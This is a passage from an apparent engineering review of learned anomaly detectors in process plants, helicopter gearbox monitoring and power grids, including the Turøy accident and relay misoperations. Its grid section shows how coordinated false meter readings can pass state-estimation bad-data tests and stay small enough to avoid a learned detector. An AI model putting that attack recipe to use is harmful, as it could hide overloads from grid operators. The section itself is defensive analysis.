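A plant could run PCA to check levels alongside change-point detection to check rates of change, but their false alarms would add up. Four detectors that each flag 0.1% of normal samples may together flag up to 0.4%, or about 12 samples a day instead of 3. The engineer could keep the total at 0.1% by setting each detector to 0.025%, but each would then catch fewer faults. For each family, the table reports the best detector for each disturbance, chosen after the tests. This also favours the classical family, which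 has four detectors while the other has two. Blakely tested the detectors one at a time and did not measure what a combination would catch within a shared false-alarm limit.

Adding more detectors of this kind is unlikely to help with replayed readings, because all of them missed the replays. Network data might help, because an attacker who replays old readings could leave traces in it. The April slides describe equipment that records network traffic and intrusion alerts alongside the plant's readings.

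### When the plant changes what it is doing

Blakely's plant was running steadily in 96.4% of the labelled segments, with no startups, shutdowns or periods of trouble. PCA suits such a plant because a single linear model of normal behaviour is enough. Blakely expects neural networks to outperform the classical methods in plants that often change state, because a network can learn several patterns of normal operation and the curved paths between them.

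That is a reasonable argument, but neither Blakely's data nor the distillation benchmark tests it, since Hartung and colleagues removed startups and shutdowns too. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues, 2025) reports a discouraging preliminary result from a small plant that distils one batch at a time and so never settles into a steady state. Neural methods that had done excellently on the Tennessee Eastman simulator gave "only very poor results" there, though classical methods might have done no better.

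A detector trained on every kind of normal operation can accept readings that are wrong for the current one. The water in the second tank described earlier normally stands near either 20 cm or 40 cm. If today's recipe calls for 20 cm and the water is at 40 cm, a detector trained on both settings will accept the reading.

*Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) tested autoencoders on an extended Tennessee Eastman simulator, in which the plant made two products, G and H, in proportions of 50/50, 90/10 or 10/90. Islam and Carden trained one autoencoder on all three settings and three others on one setting each. They then switched the plant to a different setting without passing the change to the detectors. In the worst case, the shared autoencoder flagged only two of nine runs. The separate autoencoders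 flagged every run.

The separate autoencoders had an advantage because each represented the setting the plant was supposed to be using. The shared autoencoder had learned all three settings as normal and had no information about which one the operator intended. A plant that uses separate models must therefore update the monitoring system for every planned change of setting, or the change will cause a false alarm.

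The benefit was smaller on ordinary faults. Separate training raised the average F1 from 0.46 to 0.53 and the AUC from 0.68 to 0.72. Islam and Carden set each alarm limit so that about 5% of normal samples would exceed it. With a sample every three minutes, that is about 24 false alarms a day.

### Data from real plants

Until recently, researchers outside chemical companies had few alternatives to the simulator. *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first published collection of real chemical-process data for anomaly detection. It includes labelled data from a running process at BASF, the German chemical company, and from laboratory and pilot plants. The distillation data in the 2026 benchmark come from this collection.

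Arweiler and colleagues contributed 119 batch experiments, many with deliberate faults, and paired most faulty runs with a fault-free one. They also recorded video, sound and chemical composition. Outside the chemical industry, *Benchmarking Time-Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Photovoltaic Plants*, by Bradl, Hofer-Schmitz and colleagues, uses newly collected data from two solar plants. Blakely also lists public testbeds for water treatment and distribution, which their operators deliberately attacked to produce test data.

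Werner, Arweiler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset*, expect well-labelled data to remain scarce. Faults are rare in industrial plants, records of them are often incomplete, and causing them on purpose is usually unacceptable. The BASF data, for example, have much less documentation than the university data. The best evidence about detectors therefore comes from small plants where researchers can safely cause faults, and it includes few of the severe failures that matter most for h.

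Werner and colleagues tried to fill some of the gap by simulating the batch experiments. They adjusted the simulator to one experiment, and it predicted the course of the others well. The combined dataset pairs real and simulated data for 115 experiments, but the simulations include only 36 of the 71 confirmed faults. The simulator could not reproduce foaming or corrupted sensor readings, so it can't provide examples of drifting or noisy sensors, which a controller's proof also leaves out.

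## What has learned health monitoring of aircraft caught and missed?

In 2006 and 2008, Bristow Helicopters ran a learned detector alongside the existing monitoring on its working fleet, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) published the results. The detector monitored gearboxes and the shafts connected to them. Engineers support the safety of these certified machines with calculations, tests and scheduled inspections. They have no proof that a gear will not crack, so this case differs from a learned detector supervising a verified controller.

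### From vibration to a maintenance decision

A helicopter's main gearbox slows the rotation of the engines to the speed of the rotor. Accelerometers fixed to the casing measure its vibration. If a gear with 30 teeth turns 50 times a second, its teeth meet those of the next gear 1,500 times a second, and the casing vibrates strongly at that frequency. A damaged tooth disturbs this vibration once per turn.

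Many parts vibrate at the same time, so software isolates one shaft's vibration by cutting the recording into single turns of that shaft and averaging them. Vibration in step with the shaft remains, and the rest tends to cancel out. Averaging 100 turns reduces random noise to a tenth.

The software then calculates condition indicators, each a single number measuring one feature of the vibration. One measures the strength of the vibration at the frequency at which the gear teeth meet. Another measures the strength of the vibration that repeats once per shaft turn, which increases if the shaft is unbalanced. Others measure the overall vibration or how spiky it is.

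The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018) describes the monitoring equipment on the Airbus EC 225 LP, a large helicopter. The helicopter had 25 accelerometers, eight of them on the main gearbox. A full set of measurements took about 20 minutes, and a memory card stored up to five sets per flight. After the flight, engineers loaded the data into a ground computer and looked for indicators that had passed their thresholds.

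The system is an advisory monitor, since an engineer who finds an anomaly can check the sensor, inspect or replace the part, or keep the helicopter flying under closer watch.

### A crack that the thresholds missed

In 2002, engineers removed the main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter after a detector found metal in the oil. The gearbox had a large crack in its bevel pinion, a cone-shaped gear. The vibration monitoring system had not raised an alert, and the metal came from a secondary crack that happened to release a fragment. CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) gives this case as one reason for commissioning a learned detector from GE Aviation. GE built it for Bristow's AS332L Super Pumas, initially a fleet of 15.

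The detector used Gaussian mixtures, the clusters of normal data described earlier, and took the existing condition indicators as input. For most parts, some models scored the indicators' levels and others scored how far the indicators had moved from that gearbox's own running median. Each model produced a fitness score, which fell as the data became less like the fleet's normal data. In the first trial, the detector raised an alert when three of the last four scores were below a threshold.

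GE knew that the training data contained undiscovered faults, which a detector can learn as normal. Suppose 14 helicopters vibrate at about the same level, and a fifteenth, with a damaged sensor cable, appears to vibrate at another. An ordinary mixture model would give the fifteenth its own cluster and treat its readings as normal. GE's method started with more clusters than the data needed and removed those that didn't represent the fleet in general. An engineer chose how much to remove, usually 1% or 2%, but GE used 8% for Bristow's data because sensor faults were so common. The method can still fail if a fault affects enough of the fleet to look normal.

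On the old recordings from the cracked pinion, one model's score became clearly abnormal about 40 hours before the gearbox was removed. Several indicators had risen, but none stood out on its own when GE compared it with the same indicator on more than 100 other gearboxes. The learned detector found the crack by combining them. This is good evidence that single thresholds can miss a detectable fault, but it comes from one crack, and the developers knew about that crack before they built the detector.

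### Two trials in service

For the trials, GE's server in Southampton collected data from Bristow's fleet every night. Before the second trial, GE rebuilt the models and converted each fitness score into a "probability of anomaly" between 0 and 1, with an alert threshold of 0.90. A separate trial on British military Chinook helicopters used a threshold of 0.98, so GE also calculated how many alerts that threshold would have produced on Bristow's fleet.

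| | June to November 2006 | January to December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts from the existing system | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| Alerts from the learned detector | 1,484 | 1,509 |
| Learned detector's alerts per 100 flying hours | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| Learned detector's alerts with the stricter limit | – | 587 |
| Per 100 flying hours with the stricter limit | – | 5.3 |

In 2006 the learned detector raised about eight alerts a day across the fleet, slightly more than the system it was meant to improve. Most came from a few aircraft with lasting problems. The existing system set its thresholds from a small number of readings and usually reset them after each investigation, so a persistent fault could become the new baseline. The learned detector compared each aircraft with the fleet and kept alerting. In 2008 it raised fewer alerts than the existing system, but the existing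 system's figure leaves out a new filter that could hide some alerts from the operator, so the comparison slightly favors the learned detector.

These totals mix real faults with false alarms. The CAA report illustrates the detector's performance with 15 cases from the first trial and 15 from 2007 and 2008. The table sorts them by outcome.

| Outcome | First 15 cases | Second 15 cases |
|---|---|---|
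| Only the learned detector found the fault | 6 | 1 |
| Both systems found the fault | 4 | 9 |
| Only the existing system found the fault | 1 | 0 |
| False or premature alert | 2 | 1 |
| Unknown cause | 2 | 4 |

The learned detector found ten faults in each set. Seven of those in the first set were in the monitoring equipment itself, such as sensors and wiring, compared with two in the second.

"Fault" has a loose meaning here, because GE counted an alert as correct if the operator decided that maintenance was necessary and the readings then returned to normal. But every gearbox has its own vibration signature, so replacing a healthy one could also bring the readings back to normal. Bristow asked the manufacturer for reports on the internal condition of the removed gearboxes but received none during either trial.

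Some cases have better evidence. In one, engineers moved a suspect data unit to another helicopter, and the alerts moved with it. In another, they found a worn bearing mount.

GE chose the cases as illustrations, so they can't show what share of the 2,993 alerts were real or how many faults the stricter limit would miss. The detector still flagged 14 of the second 15 cases at the stricter limit, which cut alerts by 61%. But it had flagged all 15 at the looser limit, so the comparison left out any faults it missed at both limits.

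### One miss and one unexplained alert

The existing system found one fault that the learned models missed, damage to three hinge bearings on a tail rotor. The once-per-turn vibration had risen, but the models combined it with seven other indicators, and their outputs stayed below the alert limits. GE suspected that noisy training data had contributed to the miss.

Adding indicators can hide a fault, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the indicators are independent and follow bell curves. The score is the sum of their squared distances from average, measured in standard deviations, and the alert limit is set so that 999 in 1,000 normal samples fall below it. That limit is 26.1 for eight indicators and 13.8 for two. If one indicator is four standard deviations from average and each of the others adds a typical 1 to the score, the total is 23 with eight indicators, which is below the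 limit, and 17 with two, which is above it. GE later added models that used only two shaft indicators, and these clearly flagged the tail rotor.

The false alert in the second set was for an input shaft. As with the tank's biased sensor, no single reading was unusual, but the overall vibration was too high relative to the vibration from the gear teeth. Engineers couldn't explain it and decided that no action was necessary. The case counts as a false alert because of that decision, though no one showed that the shaft was healthy.

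False alerts can lead to unnecessary maintenance, even when the monitor is only advisory. In April 2007, a brief spike in the data triggered an alert from the existing system, and Bristow replaced an accessory gearbox that might have been fit to continue. The learned models did not flag the spike. On another helicopter, a short circuit in a sensor cable led to unnecessary work on the tail rotor.

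The CAA concluded that the trials had "clearly demonstrated" the detector to be effective and practical, and its report recommended a plan to introduce such detectors on helicopters serving the UK's offshore industry. The trials give good evidence that the detector is practical, but the evidence that it is effective is weaker, consisting of one known crack and a list of mostly unconfirmed faults. The recommendation may still be sensible under the break-even rule, because a gearbox failure can kill everyone aboard, while many alerts take up only an engineer's time.

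### Warnings that come one flight ahead

GE then applied the method to rotors, which cause about as many helicopter accidents as gearboxes and shafts do. The CAA's *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data* (2012) reports the results (HUMS stands for health and usage monitoring system). An earlier study had found five rotor failures with recorded vibration data. The three in tail rotors all left some trace in the data, but the two in main rotors, a failed blade and a cracked part that holds the blades, left none.

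In one case, a blade failed on a Canadian military Bell 412, and a learned detector could have raised an alert on the flight before the last refuelling stop. In another, an arm of the mechanism that sets the angle of a Super Puma's tail rotor blades broke on the second flight of the day, and an alert was possible after the first. In the third, a hinge part cracked on another Super Puma. The existing system raised an alert, but the maintenance inspection missed the crack.

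If engineers had reviewed the data each night, as in the Bristow trials, they would have seen an alert from the day's first flight too late to act on it before the second. The CAA therefore said such a scheme would need to show alerts on board after each flight. It also found tail rotor data particularly prone to sensor problems, which can cause many false alarms. More frequent reviews would give crews less time to tell a bad sensor from a failing rotor.

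### The Turøy accident

On 29 April 2016, an EC 225 LP helicopter was carrying oil workers from a North Sea platform to Bergen when its main rotor came off near the island of Turøy. All 13 people aboard died. The design had met the certification requirements in force in 2004, according to the Accident Investigation Board Norway (AIBN).

One of the main gearbox's eight second-stage planet gears, which circle a central gear, had broken. The crack started at a tiny pit on the surface where the gear's bearing rollers ran, then grew beneath the surface and through the gear. Engineers had inspected the gears 260 flight hours earlier, and AIBN concluded that the crack had developed since then.

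The gearbox had two conventional monitors, a vibration system with thresholds and a set of magnetic plugs. The plugs catch metal chips in the oil and warn the pilots if chips bridge a small gap. Engineers had checked the plugs six times since installing the gearbox and found nothing. On the accident flight, the chip warning came 2.25 seconds after the first recorded sign of the break-up, and the recorded rotor speed was zero less than two seconds later.

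The designers had assumed that a damaged bearing would shed plenty of metal before its gear broke. This one had shed 28 mm² of metal before the accident, but the maintenance rules didn't require engineers to remove the gearbox until more than 50 mm² had been collected. The plugs caught only 12% of the metal coming from that part of the gearbox, so about 420 mm² would have to break off for them to collect 50 mm².

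Airbus maintained that the plugs were good enough for ordinary bearing damage, which keeps shedding metal. If each chip has an independent 12% chance of capture, the plugs have a 92% chance of catching at least one chip from a bearing that sheds 20, but only a 32% chance if it sheds three. AIBN did not consider 12% adequate for a part whose failure destroys the aircraft.

The figure came from a test that Airbus began after a similar gear broke on another Super Puma, which crashed off Scotland in 2009. Engineers had found a metal particle 36 flying hours before the crash, but because of a misunderstanding, nobody opened the gearbox. Airbus and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded mainly by improving the detection of metal particles. Nobody analysed the test results until 2016. The certification rules required chip detectors but didn't specify how much metal they had to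 catch.

In its reply, *EC225 helicopter accident in Norway*, EASA defends its decisions as based on what was known at the time. The 2009 failure had produced debris, so looking for debris more often seemed reasonable. This defence is fair for the unexpected type of crack, but weaker for the reliance on a monitor whose catch rate nobody had established. The safety of the fleet depended on that rate, h in the break-even rule, and the engineers were assuming its value.

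### Could a learned detector have seen the crack?

The CAA reported in 2012 that the helicopter's manufacturer, then called Eurocopter, was developing its own learned detector for the EC225, with trials due that year. According to AIBN, the system on the accident helicopter compared indicators with thresholds. A learned detector might have done better, since in the case of the cracked pinion of 2002, one found a combination of changes that the thresholds had missed.

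The recorded data make this unlikely. After the accident, Airbus reviewed every condition indicator from more than 150 flying hours and found no clear trend or abnormal vibration. The pinion's indicators, by contrast, had visibly risen. The gearbox also vibrated less than the fleet average, so a model that compared it with the fleet would probably not have flagged it. Such a review could miss an unusual combination of individually normal values. Running GE's method on the same 150 hours would test this directly, although the data from the final flight are missing.

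Bearing damage would also be expected to leave little trace in the vibration data. A single accelerometer on the casing monitored both stages of planet gears. Bearing damage produces weak, high-frequency vibration that fades with distance, and vibration from the meshing gear teeth tends to mask it. Averaging the signal over turns of the shaft doesn't help, because the bearing's vibration isn't synchronized with the shaft.

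If the indicators have the same distribution with and without a crack, even the best detector trained on them would flag cracked and healthy gears equally often. More training data can't change this, but a better measurement might. Researchers at Cranfield University found that sensors inside a gearbox detected faults better than external ones, though they had limited data and their equipment wasn't suitable for use in service. A NASA method could detect damage in planet gear bearings, but AIBN doubted that it would have found this crack.

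The investigators recommended research into better detection, but they also wanted a gearbox in which no internal failure could be catastrophic. AIBN said it might not be possible to design a sufficiently effective warning system. Before EASA allowed the type to fly again, Airbus withdrew the gears with one supplier's bearings, shortened the service life of the others and cut the interval between checks for metal from 50 flight hours to 10.

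### What regulators accept

Learned monitors are now in regular use on helicopters. *On the Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Models in Health and Usage Monitoring* (Mechouche, Houles and colleagues, 2025) describes Airbus Helicopters' experience of running them on customers' fleets. One of its two examples is main gearbox lubrication. The models use regression to predict a number, which a monitor can compare with the measured value, as the forecasting detectors described earlier do.

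How regulators treat a monitor depends largely on whether it adds to the required maintenance or replaces some of it. Permission to replace a required task is called maintenance or airworthiness credit. In 2022, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued guidance on how commercial operators can obtain it (AIN, *FAA Issues Guidance for Aircraft Health Programs*, 2022). The guidance covers the aircraft's systems, data transmission and analysis on the ground. In its older guidance on helicopter monitoring, the FAA asks for evidence that the algorithms and alarm limits work.

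Industry standards tie the strength of that evidence to the possible harm. SAE International's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025) gives a process and checklist for matching a system's integrity to the consequences of the failures it monitors. For engines, its *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* leaves the applicant and the regulator to settle the integrity level and the safeguards.

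Credit makes missed alarms more serious. Suppose an inspection finds 90 of every 100 developing faults and a detector finds 80. If the operator uses both and their misses are independent, two faults in 100 escape. If the detector replaces the inspection, 20 escape, twice as many as with the inspection alone. The trials on Bristow's fleet could not have justified such a replacement, because they didn't measure how many faults the detector missed.

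In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover both supervised and unsupervised learning. GE's helicopter detector was unsupervised, since it learned without labelled faults.

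The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). A detector that advises a maintenance engineer appears to fit Level 1, but a monitor that could shut down an engine by itself fits neither description. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

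## What do learned monitors add to the protection of power grids?

The learned detector on Bristow's helicopters could only advise an engineer. Power grids depend on monitors that can act on their own, called protective relays. A relay measures the current and voltage at a line, transformer or generator, and opens a circuit breaker to disconnect that equipment when the readings indicate a short circuit. Modern relays act within milliseconds, according to *State of Reliability* (2025) by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main grid. At that speed, nobody can check the decision first.

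Ordinary relays are conventionally engineered. Engineers choose their settings by calculation, and the relays neither learn from data nor come with a formal proof.

### Dependability and security

A relay is dependable if it trips when it should, and secure if it doesn't trip when it shouldn't. ("Security" here has nothing to do with attackers.) A missed alarm is a failure of dependability, and a spurious trip is a failure of security.

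Engineers can usually reduce failures to trip only by accepting more needless trips, and vice versa. Adding a second relay that can open the breaker by itself makes failures to trip rarer but needless trips more common, as with the two shutdown systems at Sizewell B. If both relays must agree before the breaker opens, needless trips become much rarer, but two relays that each miss one fault in 100 may together miss up to two in 100.

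### How often relays get it wrong

A misoperation is a failure to trip, a slow trip or an unneeded trip, according to the *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC. In 2024, NERC counted 1,085 misoperations against 19,370 relay operations, a rate of 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020. Regional figures for 2025 are similar. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* gives 6.0% for Texas, and WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives 4.3% for the western grid in the last quarter.

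Most misoperations are unnecessary trips. Sticht (2021), in *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS* (bulk power system), analysed NERC's records and found these trips to be "by far the leading category". Roughly half happened during a fault and the rest when there was no fault. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) lists 19 misoperations on western equipment at 300 to 399 kilovolts, 13 of which were unnecessary trips with no fault.

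Even if every misoperation in 2024 had been an unnecessary trip, about 94% of relay trips would still have been correct, whereas fewer than one alarm in 1,000 was real in the earlier example of a plant with one fault a year. Relay trips are more reliable partly because a short circuit changes current and voltage sharply, which makes it easy to recognise. The base rate of real faults is also higher, because lightning and vegetation cause thousands of them.

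The misoperation rate rises when relays have fewer real faults to clear. ReliabilityFirst sees this in the first and last quarters of the year. In the north-east, the rate rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024. Misoperations increased, but NERC also points to a fall in correct operations, which it thinks may be due to better weather, tree-cutting or investment. Better maintenance can therefore raise the rate even if relays perform no worse.

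The rate also counts all misoperations equally, however serious they are. NERC now scores each one by voltage, equipment, cause and type, on a scale from about 0.3 to 1. The worst that ReliabilityFirst recorded in 2024 scored 0.94. A relay failed to disconnect a generator during a fault because of a mistake staff had left after working on the equipment. The failure could have damaged the generator.

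### How needless trips spread a blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. Sticht reproduces a map from the official US–Canadian investigation that shows how "zone 3" relays, a kind of backup protection, helped spread the outage.

These relays divide voltage by current to get the impedance. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the impedance drops. The closer the fault, the lower the impedance, and the relay trips when the impedance falls below a set value. Zone 3 has the longest reach. It trips for faults on neighbouring lines after a delay, in case the relays there fail.

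Suppose four identical lines share a load. Each carries 1,000 amperes at 200 kilovolts, so each relay measures 200 ohms, and zone 3 trips below 100 ohms. The table shows what happens as the lines go out of service. Impedance here is simply voltage divided by current, although real relays also account for the timing between the two.

| Lines in service | Current per line | Voltage | Impedance | Zone 3 relays |
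|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 A | 200 kV | 200 ohms | No trip |
| 3 | 1,333 A | 195 kV | 146 ohms | No trip |
| 2 | 2,000 A | 180 kV | 90 ohms | Both trip |

The last two lines have no fault, but their relays disconnect them when losing them does the most harm. The load then moves to lines further away, whose relays can disconnect them too. Low impedance is normally a good sign of a short circuit, but it is unreliable on an overloaded grid. Littlewood and Rushby would call this a loss of fidelity.

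A needless trip on a quiet day may do little harm, because other lines can carry the load. The break-even rule uses a single average harm for a spurious trip, and that average hides the danger if the trips cluster in emergencies, as they sometimes do. MRO, another regional body, reports that in some protection schemes, misoperations linked to faults elsewhere are more likely to cause multiple outages than those that occur without a fault.

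Learned detectors could be especially prone to this. An emergency makes readings unusual at many substations at once, so detectors trained on ordinary operation could all raise alarms together. If each could trip a line, they would add to the disturbance.

### False data that agree with the grid model

The case for learned monitors is stronger in the control room. Operators can't measure everything on a grid, and every meter has some error, so software combines the available measurements with a model of the network to calculate the most likely voltages and power flows. The operators' other tools depend on the results of this calculation, which is called state estimation.

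State estimation includes a test for bad data. Let z be the list of measurements, x the unknown state of the grid, H the matrix that gives the measurements expected in each state, and e the measurement errors. In a simplified linear model,

z = Hx + e.

The software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the measurements best. It then adds up the squared differences between the measured values and the fitted ones, called residuals, with each divided by the typical error σᵢ of its meter:

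J = Σᵢ (zᵢ − (Hx̂)ᵢ)² / σᵢ².

A large J means that no state of the grid fits the measurements well, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

Suppose three identical lines connect substations A, B and C in a triangle. In the linear model, the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C equals the flow from A to C. If each meter has a typical error of 1 megawatt (MW) and w is the amount by which the readings break this relation, J equals w²/3. With normally distributed errors, J exceeds 10.8 about once in 1,000 tests, so the software could raise an alarm above that value.

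The line from A to C has a limit of 60 MW but is carrying 62 MW, and an attacker wants to hide this.

| Readings (MW) | A to B | B to C | A to C | w | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flows | 30 | 32 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| One reading falsified | 30 | 32 | 50 | 12 | 48 |
| Two readings falsified together | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The test catches the single false reading easily. The pair passes because the false readings describe a state that the grid could really be in. The same is true of larger networks. If the attacker adds Hc to the measurements, where c is any change in the state, the best estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residuals are

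(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

exactly the same as before. A stricter alarm limit wouldn't help, because the falsification leaves J unchanged.

Engineers can defend against this without machine learning by securing two of the three meters. The attacker can then alter only the third, and the test will catch any change much larger than 6 MW. On a large grid, engineers would need to secure enough meters to determine the whole state.

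Missing data weaken the test. With only two of the three meters working, some state fits any pair of readings perfectly, so J is always zero. In 2025, the Texas grid's state estimator found a solution more than 99.98% of the time, but Texas RE reports 92.4% availability for measurements at the points critical to the estimator. The high solution rate doesn't show that the data were genuine, since coordinated false readings also produce a solution.

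A learned detector can add a comparison with past readings. In the example, substation C receives 94 MW, but the falsified readings show 70 MW. If C normally takes about 94 MW at that hour, with a standard deviation of 5 MW, the false reading is almost five standard deviations below normal. A detector that had learned the daily pattern would flag it. Blakely's tests on industrial plants give some support for this, because the best classical detectors caught cases where the readings of related instruments shifted together.

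However, the attacker may not need such a large change. Lowering the two readings by 3 MW each would make the overloaded line appear to carry 59 MW, just within its limit. Substation C would appear to receive 88 MW, only 1.2 standard deviations below normal. An attacker who knows about the detector can choose changes of this size.

### When the network's layout changes

Grid operators regularly disconnect lines for maintenance. Suppose that at a quieter hour the three flows in the triangle are 10, 12 and 22 MW, and operators disconnect the line from A to B. The other two flows become 2 and 32 MW. If nobody updates the model, w is −30 and J is 300, so correct readings cause a false alarm. Once the model shows the line as open, the relation no longer applies and the alarm stops.

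A learned detector trained with all three lines in service would probably raise the same false alarm. It would be harder to correct, because its description of normal flows is spread through its learned parameters. Engineers would have to give it the layout as an input and train it on many layouts, or retrain it after each change. Ten lines that can each be in or out of service already give 1,024 possible layouts, and the rare ones matter most in an emergency.

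Keeping the conventional model up to date takes work too. NERC recorded ten events in 2024 in which a control room lost state estimation or the related analysis of possible failures, up from six in 2023. The main contributor was the modelling of neighbouring networks.

Normal grid behaviour also changes over the years. Texas RE reports that battery capacity in Texas grew from 1,300 MW at the end of 2021 to over 17,000 MW four years later. In two events in 2025, data centres cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). Data from 2021 would give a detector little training on conditions like these.

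### Recovering a frequency controller's logic

Attackers can also tamper with a controller instead of its measurements. In *SRLR*, Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025) tested detectors for such tampering on a simulated conventional controller that keeps a grid's frequency steady by adjusting generation. The controller switches between two formulas depending on how far the frequency is from its target. They based the simulation's parameters on earlier research modelling Great Britain's grid.

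Their method learns the controller's formulas from recordings of its inputs and outputs. A neural network proposes formulas, and software simulates each one and scores how closely it reproduces the recorded outputs. The scores, with a penalty for complexity, are used to train the network to propose better formulas. The method also identifies which formula the controller was using at each time. It estimated the switching point as 0.0979, when the true value was 0.1.

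The monitor then uses the recovered formulas to predict what the controller should do, and raises an alarm if the actual output differs too much. This resembles Mitsch and Platzer's check on a controller's commands, except that the rule comes from data instead of a proof. Someone with the controller's specification could write the check directly, but Zhou and colleagues developed their method for outside security firms, which often can't see the code because operators treat it as confidential or the supplier owns it.

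They compared the recovered logic with nine neural detectors on three kinds of attack: injecting false controller outputs, altering the controller's parameters, and repeatedly disabling the controller for short periods. The table gives F1 scores for the recovered logic and three of the neural detectors.

| Detector | False outputs | Altered parameters | Controller disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered logic | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.982 |
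| Cascaded neural network | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| Recurrent network | 0.980 | 0.929 | 0.886 |
| Autoencoder | 0.336 | 0.772 | 0.503 |

The cascaded and recurrent networks, like the recovered formulas, predict the controller's output from its input, while the autoencoder learns which combinations of data are common. The cascaded network performed nearly as well as the recovered formulas on all three attacks, so learning the controller's rule evidently mattered more than expressing it as a readable formula. The formula's clearest advantage is that an engineer can read it and see which rule the controller broke.

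These scores overstate how well every method would perform in service. Zhou and colleagues tried every possible alarm threshold on the test data and reported the best F1, which nobody could do in service. Attacks also made up 39.6% of the test points, which raises precision. The published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of roughly 0.1% to 0.2% for the recovered logic on the second and third attacks, and 2% to 3% for the cascaded network. If only one point in 10,000 were an attack, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.15% would have a precision of about 6%, even if it caught nearly every attack.

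The results look even better under a looser scoring rule that counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any point in it. The autoencoder's score for the disabled controller rises from 0.50 to 0.91.

Performance was lower on data from a real water-treatment testbed, where the recovered rules scored 0.83 and the best neural detector scored 0.76. The rules missed about 28% of the attacked points. Some false alarms occurred because equipment responded later than the rules predicted.

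The study did not test changes in the network's layout, but the recovered logic should probably still work after them, because opening a line changes the frequency readings that reach the controller but not the formula that turns those readings into commands. Deliberately retuning the controller would cause false alarms until someone updated the recovered formula.

The method assumes that sensor readings are genuine. If an attacker falsifies the frequency reading, a healthy controller responds correctly to the false value, and its output matches the prediction. The recovered logic therefore can't replace a detector for false measurements.

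### Could a learned relay trip a line?

The strongest argument for learned relays is that people make mistakes with conventional ones. NERC attributes 43% of misoperations in 2024 to human error, including 26% to incorrect settings. A relay that learned when to trip would need fewer settings, although a mistake in its training data could have the same effect as an incorrect setting.

Such a relay would have to make extremely few false trips. WECC reports 214 misoperations in 2024 on about 8,000 lines, transformers and other pieces of equipment, or one per piece every 37 years. A relay that makes one decision per cycle on a 60-hertz grid makes about 70 billion decisions in 37 years. A learned relay with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per decision would trip needlessly about every 17 seconds. Requiring several positive results in a row would help a great deal, but engineers would still have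 to show that the errors don't persist from one cycle to the next.

Pairing the learned detector with a conventional relay leaves the detector's false trips or its missed faults in place. If either device can trip the line, all the false trips remain. If both must agree, a detector that misses 10% of faults makes the pair miss at least 10%.

An advisory monitor could still help relay engineers. A wrong setting may go unnoticed until a fault occurs nearby, so the monitor could compare recordings from many relays and flag any relays that respond oddly. It could also help explain past misoperations. ReliabilityFirst warns that misoperations with unknown causes are likely to recur, and that operators hurrying to restore power sometimes reconnect equipment without finding out why it tripped.

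### What grid operators let AI do

Grid operators describe AI in the control room mainly as an aid to people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes software that gives operators "real-time insights and recommendations" so they can decide faster. In North America, NERC-certified operators are responsible for those decisions. NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, according to the American Public Power Association. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group in 2022 on how AI could help operators with problems such as data overload.

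Unlike white papers, NERC's reliability standards are binding, and one of them deals with misoperations. As Sticht summarises it, the owner of a relay that misoperates must identify the misoperation. The owner must then either plan how to correct the faulty component and assess whether the same correction applies to its other protection systems, or formally explain why not.

The owner of a conventional relay with a wrong setting can correct the setting and check other relays for the same value. If the standard applied in the same way to a learned relay, the owner would have to work out which part of the training caused the false trip, and whether every other relay with the same training would also trip falsely.

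## How do people respond to a monitor that is often wrong?

With an advisory monitor, the share of failures caught in time (h in the break-even rule) depends partly on the operator. People who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly, and some stop responding altogether. This is alarm fatigue, which psychologists also call the cry-wolf effect.

The main experiments on how people respond to unreliable monitors used simulated alarms with fixed error rates rather than learned detectors. The results probably still apply in part to learned detectors, because participants had to cope with an alarm's errors without knowing how the alarm worked.

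### Compliance and reliance

In the early 2000s, the psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means trusting its silence and getting on with other work. He argued that each depends on a different kind of error.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, explains that compliance should depend on precision, because an alarm that sounds can be wrong only by being false. Reliance should depend on how often silence is correct, because a silent alarm can be wrong only by missing a problem.

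In the earlier example of the tank's detector, 10% of a week's alarms were real. If the detector also missed one faulty sample among that week's 10,080, it was right 99.99% of the time when it raised no alarm. In theory, the operator should doubt each alarm but never worry while the detector is silent.

### Do false alarms also damage reliance?

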